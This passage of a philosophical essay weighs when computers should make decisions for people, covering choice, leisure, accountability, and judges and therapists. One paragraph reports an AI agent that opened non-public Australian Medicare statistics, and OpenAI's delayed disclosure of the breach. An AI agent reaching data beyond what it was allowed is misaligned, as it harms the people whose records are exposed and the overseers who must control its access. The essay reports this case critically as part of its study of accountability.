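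The third value is symbolic. Where people normally expect adults to choose for themselves, someone who does not get to choose may seem incompetent. Scanlon might order his own dinner, and eat worse, to avoid showing how little he knows about food. This value depends on whether other people in the society get to choose. If everyone let a computer order dinner, nobody would look foolish for doing so. But if a housing office let most tenants choose a flat and had a computer assign flats to people who had been homeless, the people assigned flats would have good reason to feel insulted.

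Scanlon does not claim that these are the only values of choice, and he accepts that having a choice can be unwelcome. If a friend and a stranger applied for the same job, he might prefer that the outcome did not depend on him, because then nobody could take it as his judgment of how the two compared or of how much loyalty should count.

### When more choice is not better

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin extends this doubt in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982). He argues that an extra option can do harm even when a person is free to ignore it. People have to spend time and effort finding out about their options, and choosing can be distressing. They also become responsible for the outcome. Before prenatal tests existed, for example, nobody could blame parents for not taking one. Parents who can take a test may face pressure from relatives and blame whatever they do, because declining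 is now also a choice.

Dworkin thinks people value being recognized as capable of running their own lives, and that they can have this recognition without an ever larger number of options. He does not conclude that they would be happy with no choices.

Psychologists have tested a narrower idea, called choice overload, that people with too many options choose less often or are less happy with what they choose. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop with either 6 or 24 kinds of jam. About 30 percent of the shoppers who stopped at the small display later bought a jar, compared with 3 percent at the large one.

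Later experiments often failed to find such an effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants and found an average effect of almost zero, although the results varied widely. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman tried to explain the variation in *Choice Overload* (2015), a meta-analysis of 99 results. They found overload more likely when the options were complex, the task was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they wanted to choose with little effort.

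Having many options is therefore not bad in itself. These experiments mostly concern consumer goods and vary the number of options in one decision, whereas the proposed goal concerns how much people decide overall. But the conditions that Chernev and his colleagues identified suggest that a program could reduce overload by making twenty pension plans easier to compare, without removing any of them or choosing one.

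The conditions of a choice can also make it nearly worthless. In Scanlon's *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, someone rushing to meet a deadline has to install a software update and clicks "Agree" without time to read the terms. She has made one more decision but gained hardly any control over what she agreed to. Enlarging what people decide is a more plausible goal if it means giving them more control over things that matter to them, rather than more occasions to choose.

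### The case for leisure

The programmer David Bruant says in *Don't let human beings do shit work* that the only purpose of computers should be to do annoying work for people, who can then do something fulfilling, creative or social. He points out that people invented irrigation because carrying water from the river was tedious.

In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people in the richer countries would be four to eight times better off and might work fifteen hours a week. He thought even that would be more work than the economy needed, but that most people were so used to working that they would want a little work to be content. He worried about how they would fill the rest of their time, because few had learned to enjoy life without the pressure to earn a living.

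The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in *In Praise of Idleness* (1932) that four hours of work a day should be enough to provide everyone with the necessities of life. He imagined a world with as many pins as it needs, whose makers work eight hours a day. Someone invents a way for them to make twice as many pins in the same time. In a sensible world, he wrote, they would all start working four hours instead of eight. In the actual world, they keep working eight hours until there are too many pins, some employers go bankrupt, and half the workers lose their jobs. The total leisure is the same in both cases, but in the actual world half the people have all of it and are miserable, while the other half are overworked.

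The computer scientist Moshe Vardi doubts that leisure alone makes a good life. In Communications of the ACM's *The Future of Work*, he predicts that machines will be able to do much of people's work by 2045, and says that giving billions of people lives of leisure would require a radical restructuring of the economy. He fears something like the Roman practice of keeping the public quiet with free bread and entertainment. Even if everyone could afford not to work, the prospect would not appeal to him, because he believes work is essential to well-being. He compares such a life to Adam and Eve's in the Garden of Eden, where they had plenty of food and nothing they needed to do.

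Some evidence supports his view. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German men over several years and found that losing a job hurt their satisfaction with life far more than the loss of income could explain. But these men lived in a society that expected them to have a job. On Scanlon's account, part of the harm might be symbolic, and that part could disappear if most people no longer worked for pay.

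Vardi's doubt is also a weaker objection to Russell than it first appears, because Russell did not expect people to be idle all day. He thought that city dwellers preferred passive pleasures such as the cinema because work had used up their energy, and that with more free time they would paint, write or study. A retired teacher who runs a choir is at leisure in Russell's sense, even though she has to choose the music, settle quarrels and plan rehearsals. Vardi is probably right that most people need something demanding to do, but that does not mean they need an employer to provide it.

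### Whether saved time becomes free time

Keynes's hundred years end in 2030. Incomes in the richer countries have grown about as much as he expected, but working hours have fallen far less than he expected. When he wrote, full-time workers typically worked somewhat under 50 hours a week. In 2023, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the average per worker was about 1,800 hours a year in the United States and 1,340 in Germany, or about 35 and 26 hours a week over 52 weeks.

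The German average is low partly because many people there work part-time. Both figures understate the growth of leisure, because people now start work later in life and live longer after they retire. Even so, a typical employee's working week is much closer to that of 1930 than to Keynes's fifteen hours. People have taken much of the gain as higher income, though not all of them had a choice, since employers usually offer jobs with fixed hours.

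Bruant's own experience shows how this can happen. As an intern, he earned €5,000 over five months for writing a program that adjusted a company's prices. He estimates that it saved the company about a million euros. He describes the benefit as money saved rather than free time anyone gained.

Studies of generative AI at work have found that it saves some time, but there is little sign of a shorter week. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that the technology seemed likely to affect, and linked their answers to official records. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, or roughly an hour of Denmark's standard 37-hour week. The records showed no significant change in hours or pay, and most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks.

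A randomised experiment gave a more hopeful result. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe, Nicole Immorlica and Christopher Stanton (2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 companies, some of whom were chosen at random to receive an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside their regular hours, so some of the time saved does seem to have become free time.

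Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye (2026) spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, they report that employees who used AI tools worked faster, took on tasks that used to belong to colleagues, and let work spread into breaks and evenings, although the company had not required anyone to use the tools. The study covered only one firm and had no comparison group, so the employees may have worked harder for other reasons too.

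Together, these studies suggest that AI can save time on a task without giving people that time back. A worker who answers email in half the time can go home earlier only if nobody fills the saved time with more work, and the employees Ranganathan and Ye studied often did so themselves. The Danish and randomised studies tested tools from 2023 and 2024. Newer systems can take over much longer tasks and so could save far more time, but employers and employees would still have to decide what to do with it.

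### When decisions and leisure conflict

Deciding takes time, so people who want more leisure have a reason to hand decisions over. Fischer describes the same conflict in software design. Software that adapts itself to its users takes little effort to use, but they lose control. They keep control if they can adapt it themselves, but then they have to learn how it works and do much of the work. He warns that giving people more say could lead to "participatory overload", in which they have to deal with problems they consider irrelevant.

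Some decisions are not a burden, however. A couple who spend three evenings planning a holiday may enjoy the planning nearly as much as the trip. If a computer planned it in a minute, they would gain three free evenings but lose something they enjoy doing. Leisure therefore conflicts only with decisions that people do not enjoy making.

One possible rule is to put human decisions first and let computers save time only where people lose no control. Everyone would then have to compare electricity contracts every year, even those who would gladly let a computer do it. Putting leisure first instead would mean handing over any decision that takes time. A person might then have whole days free but no say over where she lives or whom she sees, because a computer could decide those things faster.

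Another rule is that the computer does the preparation and the person makes the choice. This follows Licklider, and also Kay's advice to automate only the materials of one's work. It saves a lot of time at first, but a computer that prepares a decision may also do much of the judging, as when it shows a manager only the three job applications it ranks highest out of 200.

A more flexible approach is to weigh the two goods against each other in each case. Let v be the value to a person of making a decision herself, apart from how good the result is. Let g be how much better the computer's result would be, t the hours that she would save by handing the decision over, and λ (lambda) what a free hour is worth to her. She should keep the decision if

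v > g + λt

Suppose a free hour is worth £15 to her. Choosing an electricity contract takes her two hours, a computer would find one that is £40 cheaper, and she does not care about choosing it herself. Then v is 0 and the right-hand side is 40 + 30 = 70, so she should let the computer choose. Choosing a present for her husband takes three hours, and a computer would find one worth £10 more to him. If choosing it herself is worth £100 to her, she should do so, because 100 is more than 10 + 45. If she also enjoys the shopping, the 45 would be smaller.

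The prices are artificial, since few people could say what choosing a present is worth to them. But the formula shows that better computers need not take over everything. As computers improve, g may rise, which weakens the instrumental case for choosing. The demonstrative value of choosing a present is part of v, and it does not fall just because a computer gets better at it.

The formula can go wrong when someone applies it to one decision at a time, because the value of making one more decision themselves depends on how many others they still make. A person might hand over 200 small decisions in a year, each for a good reason, and find that she has lost the practice at deciding that Mill thought people needed. She would do better to occasionally review all the decisions she has handed over and take some back.

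People also differ in how much they value choice. Scanlon notes that some drivers resent even a brief buzzer reminding them to wear a seat belt, while he considers that loss trivial. No single ranking of decisions and leisure would suit both him and those drivers. As with cleaning a flat, each person should therefore choose what to give up, at least when the decision mainly affects her own life.

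That rule also needs limits, because choosing what to hand over is a decision that takes time. Someone with 300 settings to go through will probably accept whatever the designer chose, just as Scanlon's hurried user clicks "Agree". Designers can help by asking about a few broad areas, such as money or travel, and by making it easy to take a decision back. Their default settings will still influence many people.

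Many people do not get to choose which decisions a computer makes in their work. When an employer introduces a program that schedules deliveries, a dispatcher may lose the part of her job that she liked and still work the same hours. She would be worse off, with fewer decisions to make and no more leisure, even if the deliveries arrive sooner. A better scheduling program would not fix that, because she would need some say over which decisions it makes and a share of the time it saves.

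## Who answers for a decision a computer makes

A program that schedules deliveries will sometimes send a van to the wrong town. The customer will want someone to explain the mistake and pay for it, but she cannot make the program do either. Some people think this is reason enough to keep important decisions away from computers. They often cite a page, reportedly from a 1979 IBM training course, with the argument that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so "must never make a management decision".

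The page's origin is uncertain. According to *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025), the image seems to have first appeared online in a February 2017 tweet. Someone had found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. An IBM archivist searched several times without finding the presentation, although branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The date and the link to IBM therefore depend on the word of the person who posted the image, but the argument could be good whoever wrote it.

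### The missing premise

In full, the argument has three steps:

1. Nobody can hold a computer accountable.
2. Whoever makes a management decision must be someone whom others can hold accountable for it.
3. Therefore, a computer must never make a management decision.

The page leaves out step 2, that whoever selects an option must also answer for the decision. Without that step, the conclusion does not follow from a computer's inability to answer for a decision.

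It is probably true for now that nobody can hold a computer accountable. Being accountable means having to explain a decision and bear its consequences. A computer can sometimes explain a decision, as MYCIN did by displaying its rules, but it has no job or reputation to lose, and Moor points out that nobody can sue one. The claim that computers could never be accountable is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher William Bechtel thinks computers could be responsible for their decisions, though people would still be responsible for preparing the computers. A parliament could also let a program own money and pay damages out of it. But the program would not mind losing the money, and the people who built it might take less care if it paid in their place.

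The missing premise, that whoever makes a choice must answer for it, is much weaker, because people regularly answer for choices they did not make. An airline pays for its pilot's mistake, a minister explains what an official did, and an owner pays when her dog bites someone. A defender could reply that the pilot and the official may also lose their jobs, so the people who made the choices do answer for them. But the dog does not answer for the bite, and the reason nobody would let a dog run a company is that it would run it badly, not that its owner could not pay.

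In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) gives a better reason to care who makes the selection. People who have been seriously harmed may need to face the person responsible and tell them they did wrong. She argues that a computer cannot wrong anyone, any more than a heart attack can violate the rights of the person it kills.

Alrawashdeh would still let computers make some decisions. She distinguishes original decisions, such as writing the rules of a sport, from derivative decisions, such as a referee's, which apply rules someone else made. In one of her examples, a young woman arrives at a hospital with chest pain. A nurse follows the hospital's guidelines, which class the patient as low risk, and the patient has a heart attack while waiting. If the error was in the guidelines, the people who wrote them are responsible, not the nurse. Alrawashdeh would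 let a computer do the nurse's sorting if a person was willing to take responsibility for it, but not write the guidelines.

This makes the ban narrower and more plausible, but it puts the limit in an odd place. Alrawashdeh classes judges' decisions as derivative because judges apply existing laws, so her distinction alone would let a computer pass sentence. And if a computer drafted the hospital's guidelines and the directors adopted them, the woman could still blame the directors, so original decisions do not always leave the person harmed with nobody to blame.

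### How accountability gets lost

When several people could answer for a computer's decision, each may have an excuse. In the essay on Neon Vagabond, executives can say they did not know the code and never wanted it to make that decision. Engineers can say they did not control how the company used the program, or that nobody could foresee every case. The supplier's executives can blame their engineers.

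Suppose the housing office with 100 flats buys a program to rank its applicants. The program counts a one-time loan from an applicant's brother as monthly income, so she drops from 90th place to 400th and doesn't get a flat. Four people explain their part in the decision, and all of them may be telling the truth. The office's director says she relied on the supplier's assurances. The supplier says the office asked it to count all payments. The engineer says he reused a component from a payroll program, where every payment is income. The caseworker says she had no authority to change a score.

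The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands in papers from 1994 and 1996. Under the usual test for fault, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person is at fault if their act caused the harm and they were careless or meant to cause it. With software, one person often meets only one of these two conditions. The engineer may have been careless, but the applicant lost her flat because the office used the program. Reusing code makes this worse because it adds people who have never heard of the office.

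Nissenbaum describes other barriers to accountability. People excuse bugs as inevitable and blame the computer because it is the nearest cause of the harm, and companies claim ownership rights over software without accepting liability for it.

But Ladd argues that one person's being responsible does not mean that others are not. The director should have tried the program on last year's applications, the supplier should have asked what the office meant by income, and the engineer should have checked the component. Each neglected a different duty, so the blame on one does not reduce the blame on the others.

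Nissenbaum recommends presuming that someone is accountable unless careful inquiry shows that nobody was at fault. For consumer software and software with large effects on people, she also recommends strict liability, under which producers pay for harm even if they were not careless. The applicant could then claim compensation without finding out who wrote which line of code. However, Nissenbaum keeps accountability separate from the duty to pay, and the example suggests why. An insurer could settle the claim without anyone asking why the program misread the loan, and the program would then make the same mistake with another applicant.

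### Whether learning systems leave a gap

In the housing office, somebody could have found the mistake by looking. Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be no such person when a machine learns. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do. A maker passes control of a machine to its user through a manual that explains how the machine will behave. If a candle burns normally and sets a house on fire, the person who lit it is responsible, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

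A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its behaviour keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the meeting he misses costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had since altered its own settings. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. If the system uses a neural network, what it has learned is spread over a large set of numbers, so engineers can test the system but cannot tell what it will do by inspecting those numbers.

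Having an expert watch the machine will not always help. Nobody could direct sixteen lifts in a 90-floor building as fast as the computer does. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells and is used because there is no senior pathologist to do it. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, meaning a growing class of harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

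Matthias shows that nobody can predict each error, but people can still answer for the risk of errors. The programmers of the cancer detector deliberately made missed cancers very rare, accepting more false alarms in return. Suppose it examines 1,000 healthy patients and wrongly reports cancer in 50. Nobody knows beforehand which 50 it will be, but the programmers can explain why they accepted that rate, and the clinic can say whether it arranged a second test. Matthias sets statistics aside because they cannot guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing exactly what harm will follow, just as a drunk driver is responsible even though he doesn't know whom he will hit.

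Matthias allows, in a note, that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. The remaining cases are those in which everyone tested, warned and kept watch, but someone still came to harm. Society already accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. In one of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars, where signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost. An insurance fund could similarly cover the cost to a patient who received a false alarm.

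The philosopher Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denying that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technologies. This is easier to accept if responsibility includes more than blame. A patient with a false diagnosis may have nobody to blame, but she can still ask the clinic why it relied on the program and expect an answer.

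There may also be a more practical gap. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This problem differs from the one in his paper because these companies could answer for their machines if someone could make them.

John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs or fails somebody, and the person choosing may suffer for it. If two families need the last flat equally, a caseworker might be glad to let a machine choose between them. That would spare her some guilt, and so would a lottery. But the family without a flat could still ask why the office used a machine or a lottery, and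 the office would have to answer.

### What people who delegate still owe

The main reply to the IBM argument is that people remain responsible when they delegate. A hospital that lets a program prescribe can still answer for the choice of program, the patients it treats and the checks on its work, even though nobody there chooses each dose.

Moor says people have a continuing duty to question a computer that makes decisions. They have to ask what its competence is, how anyone has demonstrated it, and why, given their basic goals and values, it is better to use a computer than a person in this situation. Good answers can go out of date, for example if a program that did well with adults starts to receive children's records, or if doctors learn of a new side effect. One bad rule can affect thousands of people, as in Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that demanded money from welfare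 recipients who did not owe it.

Moor warns that economic incentives can discourage people from asking these questions. A hospital that has dismissed its pharmacists to pay for the program will be reluctant to learn that the program makes more mistakes than they did, so it would be better if someone with no stake in the savings asked the questions.

In *Computers in control*, Kuflik (1999) asks when it is rational to hand authority to a computer and when it is an irresponsible surrender of autonomy. Much depends on what "responsible" means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six senses that he distinguishes. A program that sets drug doses can be responsible for an overdose the way ice is responsible for a fall, and responsible for doses the way a thermostat is responsible for the temperature. A pharmacist can be responsible in both those ways, but she also has the duties of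 her position, can deserve praise as a responsible person, has to justify her conduct morally, and may have to oversee other people's work.

Kuflik asks how much of the pharmacist's job people could responsibly give to a computer without keeping oversight for themselves. He answers that they should never give up oversight altogether, because computers can go badly wrong. He compares this with relying on human experts. A patient does not check every prescription her doctor writes, but she can find another doctor if the treatment goes badly. A committee that reviews the program every quarter oversees it in a similar way. But a quarterly review is too slow if the program could give a hundred patients an overdose in one night, so a hospital would also need an alarm and someone with the authority to stop the program.

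Another of Kuflik's reasons for limiting what computers do is that people need to use their own faculties to live with purpose. That reason would still apply even if somebody answered for every mistake, so it belongs with the case for people making their own decisions.

A program's design can also make people more likely to forget that they are responsible. Friedman and Kahn argued in 1992 that when a computer interacts with people as if it were human, it creates the illusion of another agent between the user and the result. They recommended involving users in the design, letting them manipulate files and objects directly, and using programs that recommend actions rather than take them. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, the engineer Mary Cummings argues that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from harm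 they help to cause, especially when they see the interface as a legitimate authority.

These remedies suit a program with a user at a screen, but they do less for an applicant who only receives a letter. The housing office could help her by writing "we refused your application, and you can call this person" instead of "the system was unable to approve your application". She would then know who set up the process that led to the decision, though the decision itself would be no better.

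Some people who worked on a program may object that they neither controlled nor foresaw what it did. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze compares them to the parents of a child who breaks a neighbour's window with a ball. The parents did not throw the ball and may not have foreseen it, but people expect them to apologise, explain and help to put things right. Goetze thinks that the developers and users of a program should take responsibility in the same way, and replace a program if they cannot explain its decisions.

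The comparison with parents fits some people better than others. Parents have authority over their child, whereas a junior programmer may have no power to withdraw a program or compensate anybody. She can admit a mistake and help trace it, but only her employer can put things right.

### Two cases

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot led him to believe that he could claim the reduction after booking, which the airline's rules did not allow. Business Law Today reports that Air Canada refused the refund but admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy.

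Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In 2024 the tribunal held the airline liable. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* gives the damages as $650.88, roughly the difference between the fare Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare.

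This supports the reply that people who delegate stay responsible. The tribunal held the airline as a whole responsible, so it did not have to identify the employee who had set up the chatbot badly. But the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. And strictly speaking, the chatbot only gave advice, while Moffatt decided to buy the ticket and Air Canada's staff refused the refund.

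The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. If the airline had tested the chatbot thoroughly and it had still misled the passenger, he might have lost. The strict liability that Nissenbaum proposes would cover that case, because he would not have to show that anyone was careless.

Liability may also be too weak to make a company improve. Suppose an airline's chatbot misleads 1,000 customers a year, costing them $650 each, or $650,000 in total. The airline is liable for every mistake, but if only ten customers claim, it pays $6,500 and would lose money by spending $100,000 to fix the chatbot. Someone would need the power to ask how often the chatbot was wrong and to order a repair.

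On 6 October 2026, Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer of the AI company OpenAI, answered questions at an Australian parliamentary hearing in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon answered for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, which in June had opened non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. He also answered for OpenAI's delay in telling the government. The company learned of the breach in August but didn't notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address.

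Kwon apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling those affected, but accepted that it should have told them much sooner. He was answering for a computer's decision to open the files, which he had not made himself. The government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law, and it was not yet clear what consequences, if any, the company would face.

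### A ban or a named person

In both cases, a company answered for something its computer had done, so whoever selects is not the only one who can answer. It is much easier to accept the weaker premise that every important decision must have someone who can answer for it. This premise supports a duty rather than a ban. Whoever gives a computer an important decision should first name a person or organisation that will answer for the results. If nobody is willing and able to answer for them, the computer should not make the decision.

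The person named as responsible must also be able to find out how the computer reached its decision and change the result, and she must stand to lose something if she is careless. The housing office's director would qualify if she could see the income figures, restore the applicant to 90th place and switch the program off. A caseworker who signs each list but cannot change it would not qualify, and naming her would mainly give everyone else someone to blame.

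An organisation and a person can divide the duty to answer for a computer's decision. The supplier or the office can pay compensation, because it has the money, while the director explains the mistake and corrects it. The office should publish the director's name before it starts using the program, when she can still insist on tests and refuse to go ahead. If it chooses someone only after a mistake, everybody involved will have a reason to blame somebody else.

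A wrong dose can kill a patient, and no explanation can undo that, so there is good reason to demand strong evidence before letting a program prescribe. But a physician's fatal mistake is just as permanent, so permanence by itself is no reason to prefer the physician. If the program made far fewer fatal mistakes and the hospital answered for them, accountability alone would be no reason to forbid it.

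An applicant could have a complaint even if the office answered for every mistake in its rankings. After the director had apologised, explained the error and given her a flat, she might still object that nobody had ever thought about her situation, and that she had wanted somebody to do so before the office decided.

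## Decisions that may need understanding, mercy or an exception

Weizenbaum believed that defendants and psychiatric patients, like the housing applicant, can ask for more than a correct result. He had been led to think about the patients by ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s that held typed conversations in English. It could imitate a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school by turning a person's statements into questions. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* recounts that some of his colleagues asked for privacy so they could tell the program their secrets, and that psychiatrists suggested using such programs with real patients.

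### What an outsider can understand

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he could see no limit to the intelligence a computer might reach. But he argued that some human concerns will always be alien to a computer because it learns from different experiences than a person does. In passages from his book that Front Porch Republic quotes, he added that people know some things because they have a body, and others only because other people have treated them as human beings. For example, a judge who has been shamed in front of her family may know something about a public conviction that no record of past sentences contains.

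Moor replies that an informed outsider can be competent. His example is a physician from elsewhere, who may treat the members of an isolated community better than anyone who belongs to it. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory, pointed instead to people who can neither see nor hear, yet develop views of the world surprisingly similar to other people's (*Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, 1976).

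McCarthy's example shows that someone can reach a human understanding with far less information than usual. But people who are deaf and blind still have bodies and were brought up by other people, so they have the kinds of experience that Weizenbaum had in mind.

Moor's reply is better, because most human judges have never been in prison either. They learn what it is like from testimony, visits and reports, and people could give much of that information to a computer. If the aim is to choose the sentence that makes a new offence least likely, a computer's lack of first-hand experience is a reason to check its results closely, but not to assume they will be bad.

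### Whether a machine could cure a patient

McCarthy helped start the argument about judges when, according to Weizenbaum's book, he asked in a debate what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered that there was nothing. In the passage Moor quotes, Weizenbaum calls even asking this question "a monstrous obscenity". McCarthy's review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), called the book moralistic and incoherent. He stood by his question, as long as it was about what people could eventually tell a computer and could reliably teach one another. With that qualification, McCarthy concedes something to Weizenbaum, who thought that some of what a judge knows cannot be taught this way.

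McCarthy and Weizenbaum also disagreed about psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no good objection to a machine therapist that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that cutting connections in the front of the brain also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what the patient loses. McCarthy preferred to say that such an operation cures no one, because it destroys essential parts of the personality.

McCarthy's usage suggests a way to test machine therapy. If any damage to how patients see themselves counts against the cure, researchers should look for it as they would for a drug's side effects. McCarthy offered to debate whether building a psychiatric program with the precautions customary in medicine would be immoral. He also thought the work premature and knew of no program he would support.

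Weizenbaum feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects. He compared machine therapists with surgeons, who need some psychological distance before they can cut into living flesh. He wrote that many surgeons end up seeing everyone, including themselves, as something to cut and sew. In notes on the book, McCarthy (1976) objected that a literal ban on analysing living things into interacting parts would rule out medicine. Weizenbaum's remarks about surgeons answer this objection, because he accepted the distance as long as the surgeon kept a sense of the patient as a whole person.

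A trial has since tested a machine therapist in roughly the way McCarthy wanted. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders to either four weeks with a program called Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by about half in the Therabot group, much more than in the waiting-list group. Therabot users also rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a therapist.

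The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, and staff watched the conversations for signs of danger. The trial also did not test Weizenbaum's fear. Researchers could test part of this by asking patients of human and machine therapists, a year later, how they see themselves. But he also feared that machine therapy would change a whole culture's idea of what a human being is, and no trial of a few hundred people could detect that.

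Weizenbaum also had an objection that even a perfect trial would not answer. Front Porch Republic quotes his view that computers should not replace people in any function involving "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". If patients are owed respect as well as a cure, curing them with a program is not enough.

### Whether respect requires a person

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) develops the objection from respect without assuming that computers make mistakes. She starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people are owed simply because they are persons. She argues that when a decision could transform someone's life, this respect requires a human to endorse it as right for that person, knowing what it will mean for them. She calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision.

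Susienka is mainly concerned with decisions made within an existing relationship. A judge has duties to the defendant in her courtroom, and a doctor has duties to his patient. If a computer chooses the sentence and the judge only reads it out, nobody has fulfilled the judge's duty, even if every expert would have chosen the same sentence. Having a computer sentence every defendant would treat them equally, but Susienka thinks it would still fail to recognise any of them.

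One of her arguments would count against human doctors as well as computers. She objects that a computer bases its judgement on data about other people, and claims that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. But a patient choosing between two operations learns something important if one succeeds for 80 percent of similar patients and the other for 30 percent, and a doctor would use the same figures. The patient's real complaint would be that nobody asked how she might differ from those patients, and a careless doctor can fail to ask too.

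This also means that having a human decide is not enough. A judge who sentences forty people in an afternoon, looking up only to check each name, bears very little of the moral weight that Susienka describes. If courts owe defendants attention, they should keep human judges and give them more time for each case.

What respect for a person requires also depends on what the decision does. Whether a scan shows a tumour is a question of fact, and a patient loses little if a computer answers it, as long as a doctor explains what the result means and helps her choose what to do. A criminal sentence is different because it expresses blame. The court tells the defendant, on behalf of other people, that he has done wrong and what his punishment will be. It is hard to see how a computer could do this on their behalf unless a person had considered his case and agreed.

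Mercy is another reason to want a person to decide. A judge shows mercy when she could justly impose a harsher sentence but chooses a lighter one out of concern for the defendant. If a program takes six months off the sentence of every defendant with young children, the policy may be humane, and the people who adopted it may have been merciful. But nobody has been moved by an individual defendant's circumstances, though the defendant may not care, since he goes home six months earlier either way.

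These arguments give people a reason to keep certain decisions even if computers make them just as well, but they do not show that this reason outweighs every gain in accuracy. Suppose human judges wrongly imprisoned 50 out of 1,000 defendants and a computer would wrongly imprison only 20. Keeping the human judges would mean 30 more wrongful imprisonments, which would be hard to justify to those prisoners as respect for their dignity. Susienka accepts that a society might reasonably use the computer in such a case, but wants the society to be honest about what it has given up.

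She also does not want to stop people from choosing a computer judge, which some might prefer because human judges have a record of treating people like them unfairly. On this view, a defendant can claim or decline a human decision. A court that gave everyone a computer judge to save money would deny them that choice.

Her other argument is about the people who hand over decisions. Judges who have to impose sentences have to ask whether the punishments are fair, and citizens who take part in public decisions develop the abilities that democracy needs. She thinks both lose some of their dignity when they give up these roles. Like Mill's argument, this gives no reason why any particular defendant should be the one they practice on.

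### Whether people find human judges fairer

If machine judgement fails to respect people, we might expect them to feel disrespected. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested this in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). In two experiments, they asked Americans to rate the fairness of legal proceedings that differed in several ways, including whether the judge was a human or a computer, whether the parties had a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision.

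Participants generally thought the human judge was fairer, but the gap narrowed when the computer gave the parties a hearing and made decisions people could interpret. In some comparisons, a computer with these advantages seemed about as fair as a human judge without them.

The participants seemed to prefer human judges mostly because they believed human judges were more accurate and considered cases more thoroughly. Doubts about whether the parties could have their say, or whether the judge understood their point of view, mattered less. This suggests that many people would accept computer judges if they were convinced the computers were accurate and thorough.

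*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Gizem Yalcin and colleagues, 2023) gives Weizenbaum somewhat more support. In two experiments with 1,822 participants, people acknowledged that a computer judge would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to bring a case before one. They trusted the computer even less when the case was emotionally complicated.

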